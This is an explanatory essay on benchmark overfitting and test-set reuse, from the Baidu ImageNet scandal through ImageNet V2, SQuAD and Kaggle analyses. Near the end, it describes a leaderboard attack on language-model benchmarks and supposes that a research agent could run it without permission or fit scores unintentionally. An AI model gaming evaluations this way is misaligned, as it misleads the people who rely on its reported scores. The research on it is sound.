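Wu denied breaking any rule. In a letter printed in AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing*, he argued that "you" on the upload page meant an individual. He reasoned that his paper's five authors, with two submissions each per week, could make about 260 in half a year, so 200 was within the limit. He conceded that the team had twice sent more than ten in a week, and called that his mistake.

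Wu's reading of the sentence is possible, and it would permit nearly 240 submissions over the organisers' dates, which span just under 24 weeks. It does not explain the 30 accounts, since five people would have needed only five. *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal*, a blogger's analysis of the charts the organisers released, adds that such a rule would reward whoever could list the most collaborators. It also notes that no other team seems to have read the rule as Wu did, since Baidu's accounts had submitted more often than all the other teams combined.

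It is less certain how the team used the scores. The same blogger found three tight clusters among the later submissions, the last ending in the record, and concluded that the team had deliberately tuned its model to the test set. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence was more cautious. In *AI 'cheating' scandal makes computer science sound like a sport* (2015), he found Wu's explanation quite plausible and distinguished between making extra submissions to learn about a model and making them to game the contest. He suggested that someone analyse the submission log to find out which the team had done, and that Baidu publish its inquiry's findings. The distinction matters more for judging Wu than for judging the score, because a team that lets test results guide its next step biases the result whatever its motive.

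### What the extra submissions could buy

The organisers said that a team with many submissions can select the best of several near-identical entries and use test scores to decide which methods to pursue. The first advantage is easy to estimate.

If a model's true error rate is 4.6 percent, its measured rate on 100,000 images has a standard deviation of √(0.046 × 0.954 / 100,000), or 0.066 points. If a team submits 200 equally good entries whose errors are independent, the best measured rate will on average be 2.75 standard deviations, or 0.18 points, below the true rate. The rule allowed about 47 submissions over the same period, and the best of 47 would on average be 0.15 points below.

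Baidu's claimed lead over Google was 0.24 points. Picking the best score among equally good models could explain up to three quarters of that lead, but a team that kept to the submission limit could have made nearly all of the same gain. Breaking the limit added about 0.03 points, a seventh of the lead. These figures are generous, because versions of one model tend to fail on the same images, so their scores rise and fall together and differ less by chance. If the correlation between scores were 0.75, every gain would halve. Selection also cannot explain more than a small part of Baidu's own progress from 5.98 to 4.58 percent error, most of which presumably came from a better model.

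Tuning differs because its gains add up. Suppose each small change to a model alters the outcome on 100 of the 100,000 images, and each of those is as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The net effect on the test set then has a standard deviation of 10 images. A team that tries ten such changes and keeps the best gains about 15 images, and it can repeat the process from the model it kept. Twenty rounds take 200 submissions and gain about 300 images, or 0.3 points, with no improvement in true accuracy. A team limited to 47 submissions would complete fewer than five rounds and gain about 0.07 points. If the submissions were used this way, the breach could have produced the entire lead.

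That example assumes that the team had no other guidance and spent every submission on worthless changes, so it is closer to an upper bound than an estimate. Feldman and colleagues' attack on a different set of 50,000 ImageNet images gives a second reference point. Their starting model's first guess was right 75.1 percent of the time. A vote that used the model's confidence gained 0.42 points after 5,200 submissions. Restricting the attack to the 10,000 images with the lowest confidence raised the gain to 1.44 points, and choosing only between the model's top two guesses for each image raised it to 3.0. Scaled by √(k/n) to 200 submissions and 100,000 images, the 3.0-point gain shrinks to about 0.4. Baidu's model made far fewer errors under its more lenient score, which would have left less room for such gains. Feldman and colleagues also doubted that a well-intentioned researcher would stumble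 on an attack this elaborate.

So the team may have gained almost nothing from its extra submissions, or its whole lead. We can't tell which from the total number of submissions. Lawrence suggested that the order of the entries and the differences between them might show it, but the organisers declined to interpret any team's results, in order to stay neutral.

### Orders, logs and punishment

The case is mixed evidence about norms. The rule was on the upload page, and breaking it took only a new account. If the blogger's reading of the charts is right, no rival submitted nearly as often as Baidu. This apparent restraint could have come from belief in the rule or from fear of exposure, since every rival knew that the server kept a record, and the charts would look the same in either case.

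The chart also doesn't rule out smaller breaches. In an earlier post, *Baidu and the Imagenet Challenge* (2015), Lawrence suggested that the organisers may have found the breach because it was so naive. A group that sent six entries a week from three accounts under unrelated names would have looked like three small groups. Even Baidu's submissions went unchallenged for more than five months, and the organisers acted only after the team had claimed a record. A later Kaggle case involved more concealment. Slashdot's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that the winning team in a $10,000 contest to help shelter animals find homes had scraped test data from the adoption website and disguised its use. Kaggle disqualified the team only after it had won.

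The Baidu case is discouraging for anyone who relies on researchers' convictions to prevent gaming, because nobody's private sense of fair testing stopped the submissions. According to Baidu, several engineers knew of the limit, or at least of the need for more accounts, and followed instructions anyway. According to Wu, they believed that the rule permitted what they did. Lawrence blamed the research community for attaching so much prestige to a score on "a data set of pictures" that somebody under pressure might make a silly decision.

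The response shows that a shared norm existed and that others would enforce it. Wu lost his job and his team lost a year of competition over a gain of a few hundredths of a point from selection, or a few tenths from tuning. Baidu, which had told the South China Morning Post and others of an "honest mistake", later introduced training sessions and a scientific advisory panel. Any laboratory that was watching learned that breaching the submission limit could have serious consequences.

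Baidu dismissed a team leader over two hundred submissions to a server that could count them. The 50,000 images that Feldman and colleagues discussed were ImageNet's validation set, whose labels the organisers had released to everyone. Anyone could test a model on those images without an account, a log or a limit, and two hundred checks would have been an ordinary week's work. Researchers had published hundreds of results on the set, and Feldman and colleagues estimated that tuning had probably added thousands of further checks.

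## Fresh test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 2018 to 2020

If years of unlogged checks had inflated scores on ImageNet's public validation set, the same models should do worse on new photographs of the same kind. The same reasoning applies to CIFAR-10, a smaller photograph benchmark on which researchers had tuned models for almost ten years. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) tested 30 models on about 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) did the same for ImageNet and extended the CIFAR-10 comparison to 34 models. Every model lost accuracy on the new images, but the ranking hardly changed.

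### Rebuilding the test sets

In CIFAR-10, a program sorts 32-by-32-pixel photographs into ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Its makers took the images from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures that search engines had returned for about 75,000 keywords. Every CIFAR-10 image has an exact copy in that collection, so Recht and colleagues could look up the keyword behind each one and draw new images with the same mix of keywords. This mix matters because the most common keyword for airplanes is "stealth bomber", and a new set full of airliners would have been a different test. One author took the role of the students who had labelled the original images and picked about 9,000 candidates. Another checked them, as the original researchers had done. The team removed near-copies of old images and ran no models until the new set, called CIFAR-10.1, was complete.

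For ImageNet, which was harder to copy, Recht and colleagues replicated the validation set, because most papers tune on it and report scores from it. They gathered 208,145 candidate pictures from the photo site Flickr, all from the period just after the original collection ended. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then viewed grids of 48 pictures and clicked on those that showed a given object. The share of workers who click on a picture is its selection frequency. The grids also included some of the old validation pictures, so Recht and colleagues could measure selection frequencies for the old set too. For each of the 1,000 classes, they then drew ten new pictures with a spread of selection frequencies similar to that of the old set.

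Finally, they looked through all 10,000 pictures by hand and replaced unsuitable ones over 33 rounds. In one round they noticed that about half of the great white shark pictures showed statues or museum models, which were less common in the original test set, and replaced some of them. The result is known as ImageNet V2.

The researchers tested 34 CIFAR-10 models and more than 60 ImageNet models, spanning about a decade of research. Where possible, they used code or trained models published by the original developers. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set than on the original, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set.

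| Benchmark | Model | Old test set | New test set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (a simple older method) | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

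The ImageNet figures count only a model's first guess, which is stricter than the five-guess measure in the Baidu case. On the five-guess measure, the best model's accuracy fell from 96 to 90 percent, a drop equal to about five years of progress.

### Three possible sources of a drop

Recht and colleagues split each drop into three parts. Let S be a model's score on a test set, and let A be the accuracy it would have on an unlimited supply of images like those in that set. Then

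S_old − S_new = (S_old − A_old) + (A_old − A_new) + (A_new − S_new).

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which adaptive overfitting from reuse of the old test set has inflated the old score. The second is the distribution gap, which appears if the new images are harder than the old ones. The third is sampling error, which comes from the chance selection of images for the new set.

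Sampling error cannot be the main cause of an 11-point drop, because with 10,000 images, chance would move a score by more than 2 points only about once in 10,000 tests. Overfitting and harder images are more difficult to tell apart, because nobody can observe A_old. If only one model is tested, an 8-point drop could come entirely from either.

Comparing many models helps show whether higher scores came from fitting the old test images. Researchers build new models on whatever scored well before, so if such fitting explains the later models' higher scores, their advantage over earlier models should shrink on new images.

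On the old CIFAR-10 test set, the best model in the comparison, a PyramidNet, led the widely used ResNet-110 by 4.9 points. If that whole lead had come from fitting the old images, both networks would have scored about 85 percent on the new set. If half of the lead had been real, the PyramidNet would still have lost much of its advantage, unless the harder images widened what remained. Instead, the lead grew to 10.3 points. On ImageNet, AlexNet, the Toronto network that won the 2012 contest, trailed PNASNet by 26.4 points on the old images and by 28.2 on the new ones.

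Across all the models, gains on the old test sets came with larger gains, on average, on the new ones. A straight line fitted to the CIFAR-10 scores has a slope of 1.69 (95 percent confidence interval 1.63 to 1.76), which means that each point of improvement on the old test set came with about 1.7 points on the new one. The slope for ImageNet was 1.11 (1.07 to 1.19). No CIFAR-10 model moved more than four places in the ranking of 34, and the top four kept their order. Even small gains tended to carry over to the new images. In the 2018 study, Recht and colleagues found that adding a training technique called Cutout to one network raised its score by 0.12 points on the old images and about 1.5 on the new ones.

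The slope is weaker evidence than the ranking, because a harder test usually lowers weak models' scores by more points than strong models' scores. ResNet-110's error rate grew 2.3 times on the new images, from 6.5 to 14.8 percent, while the PyramidNet's grew 2.8 times, from 1.6 to 4.5 percent. If the harder images should have multiplied both error rates by 2.3, the PyramidNet's true error rate on images like the old ones would be about 2.0 percent instead of 1.6, and overfitting would account for 0.4 points of its 4.9-point lead. This calculation is rough, and the new set is small enough for chance to explain the difference, but it suggests that a slope well above one can hide a little overfitting, though not a lot.

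Recht and colleagues conceded another gap in the argument. If reuse inflates every model's score by the same amount, neither the ranking nor the slope will change. They thought testing for this would require new images drawn from exactly the same source as the old ones.

In a side experiment, the researchers divided CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images into five groups, moved the old test images into the training data, and held out one group at a time for testing. They retrained three networks on each of the five arrangements. If designers had tuned these networks to quirks of the old test images, the networks should have done worse on the held-out groups. None of the 15 results was more than 0.1 points below the same network's score on the old test set, and most were slightly above it. A similar check with one ImageNet model also found no loss. The check isn't perfect, since designers also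 tune their models to do well on the training images, but the results are hard to reconcile with an adaptivity gap of several points.

### Why the new ImageNet images were harder

That left the distribution gap, which Recht and colleagues had less success explaining. They tested several possible causes on CIFAR-10. About 8 percent of the old test images were near-copies of training images, but removing these would lower a typical score by only 0.6 points. Adjusting a network's settings for the new set recovered half a point. Nine graduate students who labelled the hardest images from both sets did slightly better on the new ones, so the new images were apparently not harder for people. A network trained to tell old images from new ones was right at most 53.1 percent of the time, barely better than chance. In the end, Recht and colleagues conjectured that small differences in how people had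 chosen the images caused the gap.

On ImageNet they could test this conjecture, because they had made three versions of the new set from the same pool of candidates.

| How they chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the spread in the old set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random among those at 0.7 or above | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

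Choosing clearer pictures could eliminate the entire drop. The matched version was puzzling, though, because it was much harder than the old set. The old images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so the two sets should have been about equally difficult.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the difference to noise in the selection frequencies. Recht and colleagues had based each frequency on about ten workers, so a mediocre picture could score well by luck. The old ImageNet pictures had already passed a quality filter, whereas the Flickr candidates had not and included many more mediocre ones. An old picture that eight out of ten workers clicked on was probably clear, but a Flickr candidate with the same score was more likely to be a mediocre picture that had scored well by luck. Matching the two by their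 measured frequencies therefore paired good pictures with slightly worse ones.

Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the problem with two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and the coins in the other are fair. Someone flips each coin ten times. About one in a thousand of the fair coins comes up heads every time, and the person picks those as matches for the rigged ones. The two groups have identical records so far, but ten more flips of each coin would show the difference.

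Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each picture and found average selection frequencies of 85.2 percent for the old images and 80.7 percent for the new ones. In the original measurements, the new images had looked slightly clearer, at 73 percent against 71 for the old ones. The original data also suggested that noise in the frequencies had affected the matching. When they repeated the matching with only five of the original workers per picture, which makes the frequencies noisier, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points.

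They then estimated how the models would have done on new images that truly matched the old ones. Of the original drop of 11.7 points (± 1.0), only 3.6 points (± 1.5) remained. Even that may be too high, since their model left out other likely biases, such as some workers clicking more readily than others. The old images had also passed review by two sets of workers, years apart, while the new ones had passed only one.

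The correction also changed the slope, from 1.13 (± 0.05) in their analysis to 1.01 (± 0.09). ImageNet gains still carried over to new images, but it is no longer clear that they were larger there. If the slope were 0.92, the low end of the uncertainty range, about 2 of the 26.4 points separating AlexNet from PNASNet would not have carried over. The remaining 3.6-point drop could include some overfitting that affected all models equally, but Engstrom and colleagues could not separate it from ordinary differences between the two sets of images. Their reanalysis covered only ImageNet, so it does not explain the drop on CIFAR-10.

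### Recovered digits and new reading questions

For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, new test data already existed. Its creators had prepared 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000, possibly because computers of the time were too slow to process the full set, and the other 50,000 were later lost. In *Cold Case* (2019), Yadav and Bottou recovered them from the original handwriting scans. The published description of how the creators had cropped, shrunk and centred the scans was incomplete, so Yadav and Bottou adjusted their own procedure until it reproduced the known training images. No pixel differed by more than 3 on a scale of 255, although about one image in 400 was shifted by a pixel.

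This is a cleaner test than a new set of photographs, because the recovered digits came from the same collection as the published ones and nobody had been able to tune on them. Error rates rose for every kind of model. LeNet-5, a network from the 1990s, went from 0.82 to 1.08 percent, and the best model went from 0.24 to 0.32 percent. The models ranked in almost the same order as before. Yadav and Bottou concluded that test sets become less reliable with repeated use, but far less than people had feared.

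Recht and colleagues could not exclude a constant inflation of scores, which would produce a rise like this one, shared by all models. The rise could also have an innocent explanation. All the models were tested on the same two sets, so if the published digits happened to be slightly easier, every model would have done better on them. The published test set is also not quite a random sample, because just 48 Census Bureau employees wrote nearly half of its digits, and their writing is unusually clean. Whatever the cause, LeNet-5 lost about a quarter of a percentage point of accuracy after twenty-five years of experiments on one small test set.

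Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, extended the test from images to language. In the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), a program gets a Wikipedia passage and a question, and has to pick out the words in the passage that answer it. The F1 score measures how far the program's words overlap with the correct ones, from 0 to 100. Entrants had to upload their models to a server that kept the test questions secret, so Miller and colleagues could rerun over 100 models exactly as submitted. They wrote a new test set from other Wikipedia articles, using the original instructions and much of the original code.

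Scores on the old and new Wikipedia questions differed by 1.5 points on average. The slope was 0.92, so here gains on the old questions shrank slightly on the new ones. XLNet, the top model, fell from 95.1 to 92.3, while BiDAF, a much older model, fell only from 77.2 to 76.5. The new questions were probably a little harder for high scorers, because the researchers' own scores fell almost as much as XLNet's. They answered about 1,000 questions from each set, and their average fell from 95.1 to 92.4. Overfitting would also make the top model drop more, but it would not explain the drop among people, who had not been tuned to the old questions. Miller and colleagues found no evidence of adaptive overfitting.

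SQuAD can also be used to compare hidden and open test data. Besides its secret test set, it has a development set with public answers, which researchers used heavily to choose between models. If unlimited access did serious harm, development scores should have been well above test scores. The two matched closely for all but three models, which had been trained on the development questions. This made their development scores meaningless, but not their hidden test scores. The three stood out clearly on the graph, so the comparison could detect severe leakage.

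### 120 Kaggle contests

A few famous benchmarks might be unusual, so *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), examined 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. As in the Netflix Prize, Kaggle normally uses a public part of the test data for the running leaderboard and a private part to decide the winner. When the split is random, both parts come from the same distribution, so the difference between a model's public and private scores directly estimates how much its makers overfitted the public part.

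Roelofs and colleagues focused most on the 34 contests scored by accuracy. They compared public and private scores for all submissions, then for the 10 percent with the best public scores, which had probably adapted most to the leaderboard. Finally, they calculated how often a gap as large as the observed one would arise if the model's mistakes were split at random between the public and private test data.

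In all but one of the 34 contests, public and private scores rose together almost one for one. The average gap was within 2 points in 29 contests, and positive and negative gaps were about equally common among them. The top submissions were less consistent. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, with 24,532 submissions, the best public scores were about 1 point higher than the matching private scores. In a speech-recognition contest of similar size, the best entries did about 1 point better on the private data.

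The random-split calculation was the most sensitive of the three comparisons, and it showed traces of overfitting. In the four largest contests, improbable gaps were most common among the top submissions and least common among teams' first attempts, as overfitting would produce. But the effects were typically below 1 point, and some of these test sets contain hundreds of thousands of examples, so even a tiny gap counts as improbable.

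The five contests with larger gaps all had some defect. In one, on recognising floor surfaces from a robot's sensors, the organisers had not split the data at random. In another, the test data were brain recordings from only seven people. The other three had between 300 and 500 test examples in total. Roelofs and colleagues suggested 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting.

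Results were similar overall in contests with other scoring rules, with similar exceptions. The appendix to the meta-analysis lists several contests in which contestants knew which examples were private, in one case because the organisers had put the public and private examples in separate files. In a contest on cancer treatment, a team found the test data on a public website with the answers, and the organisers had to run a second stage with a new test set.

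Averages over thousands of entries can also hide what individual teams do. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest with almost 2,000 participants on detecting the Higgs boson. One team said it had "played" the public leaderboard, adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team came first in the public ranking but eighth in the final one. *MLE-bench* (2024), a benchmark that scores AI agents on past Kaggle contests, uses the private leaderboards because its developers saw that submissions sometimes overfitted the public ones.

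Only private scores count for the prize, so contestants have a selfish reason to avoid overfitting to the public leaderboard. The small gaps between public and private scores are good evidence of how much damage leaderboards do, but weak evidence of whether contestants would hold back if the public score decided the winner.

### What fresh test data can and cannot reveal

The benchmark results also don't show that researchers exercised restraint. Researchers commonly tuned model settings directly on the test set, as Recht and colleagues note, and the scores still held up, so something other than withheld test sets must have protected them. The worst-case bounds of 2015 were still correct, but ordinary research was far from the worst case.

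Nearly all of these studies concern classification, and most of the test sets have thousands of examples, so this reassurance applies mainly to benchmarks of that kind. SQuAD is a partial exception, since its answers are stretches of text. *MS MARCO* (2021) reports a check on a leaderboard for systems that rank search results. The system that ranked first on 5,793 public queries came third or fourth on average, depending on the measure, on a private set. That set had only 45 queries, so the drop could be overfitting or chance. Roelofs and colleagues didn't study contests to predict quantities such as prices, and the exceptions they found show that small test sets can give badly misleading scores.

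Recht and colleagues mostly tested popular models with public code. A laboratory that had trained on test images would have had good reason not to publish its code, and its model would then be missing from the comparison.

A new test set made by the same process also inherits the old one's flaws. Yadav and Bottou found that a rounding error by MNIST's creators had left the digits about half a pixel off centre. Networks trained on correctly centred digits do substantially worse on the standard test, so part of a good MNIST score comes from learning the mistake. Because Yadav and Bottou set out to reproduce the original processing, their recovered digits have the same offset, and relying on it doesn't lower a model's score on them.

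SQuAD's new Wikipedia questions also tested only one kind of text. Miller and colleagues used the same procedure to write three more test sets from other sources. On average, the models scored 3.8 points below their original results on New York Times articles, 14.0 points below on Reddit posts and 17.4 points below on Amazon reviews. The human readers lost only about 3 points on the Amazon reviews, roughly what they had lost on the new Wikipedia questions. Models that did better on SQuAD still tended to do better on all of these texts, so the progress was real, but the best models read product reviews far less well than their SQuAD scores implied.

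## Why reused test sets misled so little

In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues at Kaggle write that they were "deeply surprised" by how little harm years of reuse had done to benchmarks such as ImageNet. Most of the proposed explanations concern the tasks themselves, or habits that researchers adopted for reasons other than keeping scores honest. Only the features of the tasks would also limit overfitting by people who don't share those habits.

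### Similar models make similar mistakes

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared every pair among 66 ImageNet models. They counted two models as agreeing on an image if both got it right or both got it wrong. The models' average accuracy was 75.6 percent. If their mistakes had been independent, two models would have agreed on about 62 percent of images, but they agreed on 85 percent. All 66 models were right on 27.8 percent of the images and all were wrong on 4.7 percent.

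If one model's score is close to its true accuracy, a second model that agrees with it on most images can benefit from luck only on the rest. The agreement rates imply a correlation of about 0.6 between two models' mistakes. At that correlation, picking the best of many equally good models inflates the score by about a third less than if the mistakes were independent. For 1,000 models and ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the inflation falls from about 0.6 percentage points to 0.4.

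Mania and colleagues calculated how many models researchers could score on those images and still be 95 percent sure that every score was within one point of the model's true accuracy. The standard formula gives about 257,000 models, and accounting for the models' similarity raises this about fourfold. If some images are also assumed to be easy for every model, and mistakes on the others to be independent, the number reaches about 100 million. Arora and Zhang (2021) object in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* that this assumption is hard to verify. Mania and colleagues concede that ImageNet models don't satisfy it exactly, though they think the departures from it probably help.

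These numbers apply to models that researchers choose before seeing any scores. For researchers who adapt as they go, similarity helps only if all the models they might have built are alike, including the ones they would have built had the scores been different. Even the figure of 257,000 is large, though, which suggests that the test set's size provided much of the protection against simple selection.

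Mania and colleagues leave open why the models are so similar. Part of the reason is presumably that some photographs are harder than others for any model. Another part is that researchers habitually train on the same images and borrow one another's designs. They do this to save work and get good results, and a side effect is that the test set stays useful for longer.

Models found by some kinds of automated search also make similar predictions. Mania and colleagues ran DARTS, a program that searches for network designs, on CIFAR-10. Twenty of its candidates, picked at random, agreed on 97.5 percent of images, compared with about 94 percent if models of their accuracy had made independent mistakes. The 20 highest-scoring candidates agreed slightly more often. A test set can support 10 to 12 times as many models of this kind as the standard formula implies, so a search through thousands of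 variants of one design overfits the test set less than the number of variants would suggest. But a program that can submit any list of answers need not stay within one family of models. The random lists in Blum and Hardt's leaderboard attack, for example, agree with one another no more often than expected by chance.

### More answers to choose from

That attack works best when each question has two possible answers, because flipping every answer in a list that scored below chance produces one that scores above chance. With 1,000 categories, learning that an answer is probably wrong still leaves 999 others.

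Feldman and colleagues showed that, for a test set with n examples and m classes, an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the answers and makes a moderate number of submissions, k, can inflate a score by at most about √(k/(nm)), ignoring a logarithmic factor. The number of submissions needed for a given inflation therefore grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. Their own efficient attack falls short of this limit, because the number of submissions it needs grows with the square of m. They suspect that no attack that treats each example separately can do better.

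CIFAR-10 and MNIST have only ten classes, so the number of classes explains less of their durability than of ImageNet's. Even on ImageNet, the effective number of classes is well below 1,000, because a researcher with a good model can rule out most classes for most images. Feldman and colleagues suggest treating n as the number of images that are still hard to classify, and m as the number of plausible labels for each. Their most successful ImageNet attack exploited this by choosing only between a model's top two guesses.

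The number of possible answers depends on the task, not on researchers' restraint. Having many possible answers slows an attacker throughout the search, but only if the attacker sees nothing except a total score. If the feedback also showed which images a model got wrong, the attacker could switch those images to the model's second guess, resubmit, and then try the third guess on the ones still wrong. The best ImageNet models had the right category among their top five guesses for 96 percent of the old images, so five submissions would raise such a model's accuracy from about 83 percent to about 96 percent.

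ImageNet's validation labels were public, so researchers could have trained on the answers. The models that Recht and colleagues tested apparently had not been trained this way to any great extent, because a model that had memorised the labels would have lost its lead on new photographs. A norm probably did contribute here. Arora and Zhang call the ban on training on the test set "a basic tenet of data hygiene". But fear of exposure could have had the same effect, since a near-perfect score would have attracted suspicion and other laboratories would have failed to reproduce it from the published method. We can observe only that researchers largely avoided the crudest and most detectable kind of gaming.

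### Methods short enough to describe

A modern image network has millions of adjustable numbers, which could in principle store a great deal about a test set. Arora and Zhang argue that very little of this capacity matters. They imagine a referee who, like Rip van Winkle, fell asleep when the test set was created. The referee knows everything known at that moment and nothing discovered since. A model's developers must describe their method in enough detail for the referee to train an equally good model.

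The referee starts training from different random numbers and ends up with different parameters, so any information the method contains about the test set must be in the description, not in the developers' own parameters. A description of b bits can specify at most 2^b methods, so the counting argument from the 2015 papers limits the error of the score to a constant times √(b/n).

The description has to spell out every discovery made after the test set was created. The referee already knows older techniques such as momentum, so "Train with momentum 0.9" is enough. Batch normalisation came after the ImageNet test set and needs a full explanation, because it may have become popular by raising scores on such benchmarks.

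Arora and Zhang wrote descriptions of two well-known ImageNet models and counted the bits in each description. The errors below are top-5 errors on the 50,000 validation images, and the limits hold with 95 percent confidence.

| Model | Measured error | Length of description | Upper limit on true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4.49% | 426 to 1,032 bits | 7.39% to 9.49% |
| DenseNet-264 | 5.29% | 362 to 980 bits | 8.08% to 10.35% |

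The lower figures are based on the assumption that the referee already knows AlexNet, the Toronto network. This is plausible because its developers worked on the 2010 version of the data and their paper was due before the 2012 contest began. The higher figures are calculated without that assumption and with a less generous way of counting English text.

The limits are loose but still informative. Under the least favourable one, ResNet-152's true error could be twice its measured error. The Toronto team's error in the 2012 contest was 15.3 percent, so even in that case roughly half of the improvement since then was real.

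The number of attempts doesn't appear in this bound. A laboratory that tries a million variants of a method and publishes the best one has made a choice that takes about 20 bits to describe. An enormous search is therefore fairly harmless if it ends in a simple recipe, but not if it ends in a long program full of unexplained special cases. With a description of 20,000 bits, a measured error of 4.49 percent would be compatible with a true error of about 41 percent. Unrestricted code can even include a list of the correct answers for all 50,000 images, which would take about 500,000 bits.

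This explanation comes closest so far to crediting a norm. Arora and Zhang's argument relies on researchers being expected to describe their methods well enough for others to reproduce them, which referees can enforce. Nobody requires the methods to be short, though. Researchers presumably prefer simple ones because other people can understand and adopt them. The argument doesn't apply to a language model whose developer keeps the training data secret. No referee could retrain such a model from its published description, and web text collected after a benchmark's release may contain the answers.

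### Chasing the record

Blum and Hardt suggested an explanation: researchers who react mainly to convincing improvements over the previous best are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves. First-guess accuracy on ImageNet rose by about 26 points from AlexNet to PNASNet. If researchers had reacted only to gains of at least half a point, they would have reacted to the test set at most 53 times, however many models they had tried.

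Hardt and Recht call a version of this the leaderboard principle. Because publication favours record results, researchers publish a model only if it clearly improves on earlier ones. A similar preference for positive results fills psychology journals with false findings. On a benchmark, this preference does some good, because a failed model that nobody else hears about can't influence other researchers' next attempts, though the people who saw it fail can still learn from it.

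Hardt and Recht describe both model similarity and the leaderboard principle as norms of machine-learning practice, though they don't believe the two explain everything. The word "norm" fits both only loosely, because they are regularities in what researchers do rather than expectations about fair testing. A researcher who cares only about prestige will chase records as eagerly as anyone else. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from Hardt's research group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes machine learning as a discipline in which "anything goes" and the benchmark is the only mechanism that moderates research. In an essay for the institute, Hardt wrote that the field had neglected the methodology of benchmarks and got away with it "mostly by sheer luck".

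It is also hard to check how researchers really use scores. Arora and Zhang raise this problem with a related theory, that researchers have short memories and new models borrow little from papers more than a year or two old. They find the theory interesting but apparently untestable, and point out that it doesn't help people recognise overfitting when it happens. Record-chasing is similarly hard to test, because few laboratories publish every score they looked at and what they did next. An automated search that stores all its scores and uses them to choose the next experiment does not have this habit unless somebody builds it in.

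### Several scores instead of one

Record-chasing limits the damage only if records are rare. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, point out that records stop being rare when "best" has several meanings. Language-model benchmarks often report a score for each of several tasks, and users who care about different tasks will rank the models differently. Suppose three models have error rates of 10 and 90 percent, 40 and 40 percent, and 90 and 10 percent on two tasks. Each model is best under some weighting of the two tasks. With more tasks, a long series of submissions can each set a record under some weighting, and every record gives the developer new information about the test set.

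Allouah and Duchi worked out how large a test set must be to track the best score reliably under every weighting. For any fixed number of tasks, the test set only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of submissions, as in the original Ladder. But once the number of tasks is a large enough multiple of that logarithm, the test set has to grow with the square root of the number of submissions, the same rate as for a system that must answer every adaptive question accurately. The rate stays the same even if the leaderboard hides the scores and shows only which model is approximately the best.

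They then attacked four real language-model benchmarks using archived results. For each benchmark they chose two models with different strengths and generated thousands of "routers", each sending every question to one of the two models at random. Their final entry gave each question to whichever model most of the successful routers had chosen. They compared two kinds of feedback. With overall feedback, the attacker saw a router's total score only if it set a new record. With task feedback, the attacker saw a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all of them and better on one.

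A false winner is a final entry that ranked first among the genuine models on the reused questions but not on held-out questions.

| Benchmark | Routers submitted | False winners with overall feedback | False winners with task feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 32,768 | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 2,048 | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 32,768 | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 32,768 | 61.2% | 100% |

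On average, the attack produced a false winner in 95.2 percent of 250 trials with task feedback and in 48.5 percent with overall feedback. None of the final entries ranked first on the held-out questions.

The figure for overall feedback is also troubling, because record-chasing is supposed to make this kind of feedback safe. One reason it was so high is that the attacker learned of every new record, however small. When Allouah and Duchi released only improvements of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, the rate of false winners fell from 56.0 to 8.4 percent with overall feedback, but only to 66.8 percent with task feedback. Larger margins reduced the rate further but could also hide real improvements.

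Model similarity did not prevent the attack either. Two routers could score differently only on questions where the two underlying models scored differently, so the attacker worked on those questions.

Allouah and Duchi built this attack deliberately, and they leave open how often ordinary development runs into the same weakness. A human team would have little reason to submit 32,768 random routers, and most leaderboards would not accept them. But a router takes only a few lines of code, and scoring one from archived answers takes almost no compute. A research agent with its own copy of a benchmark could run the whole procedure without asking anyone's permission. It could also do something similar unintentionally, by combining whatever had scored well.

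### Contests where the protection failed

The 2014 Higgs boson contest on Kaggle lacked one of these protections because it had only two classes. Entrants had to separate simulated particle collisions that produced a Higgs boson from those that did not. The scoring rule also gave most weight to the small group of collisions that a program was most confident about, which probably left more room for luck than plain accuracy would have. One team tuned to the public leaderboard and fell from first place to eighth. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets*, its results peaked sharply at one setting on the public data, but the peak did not appear on the private data.

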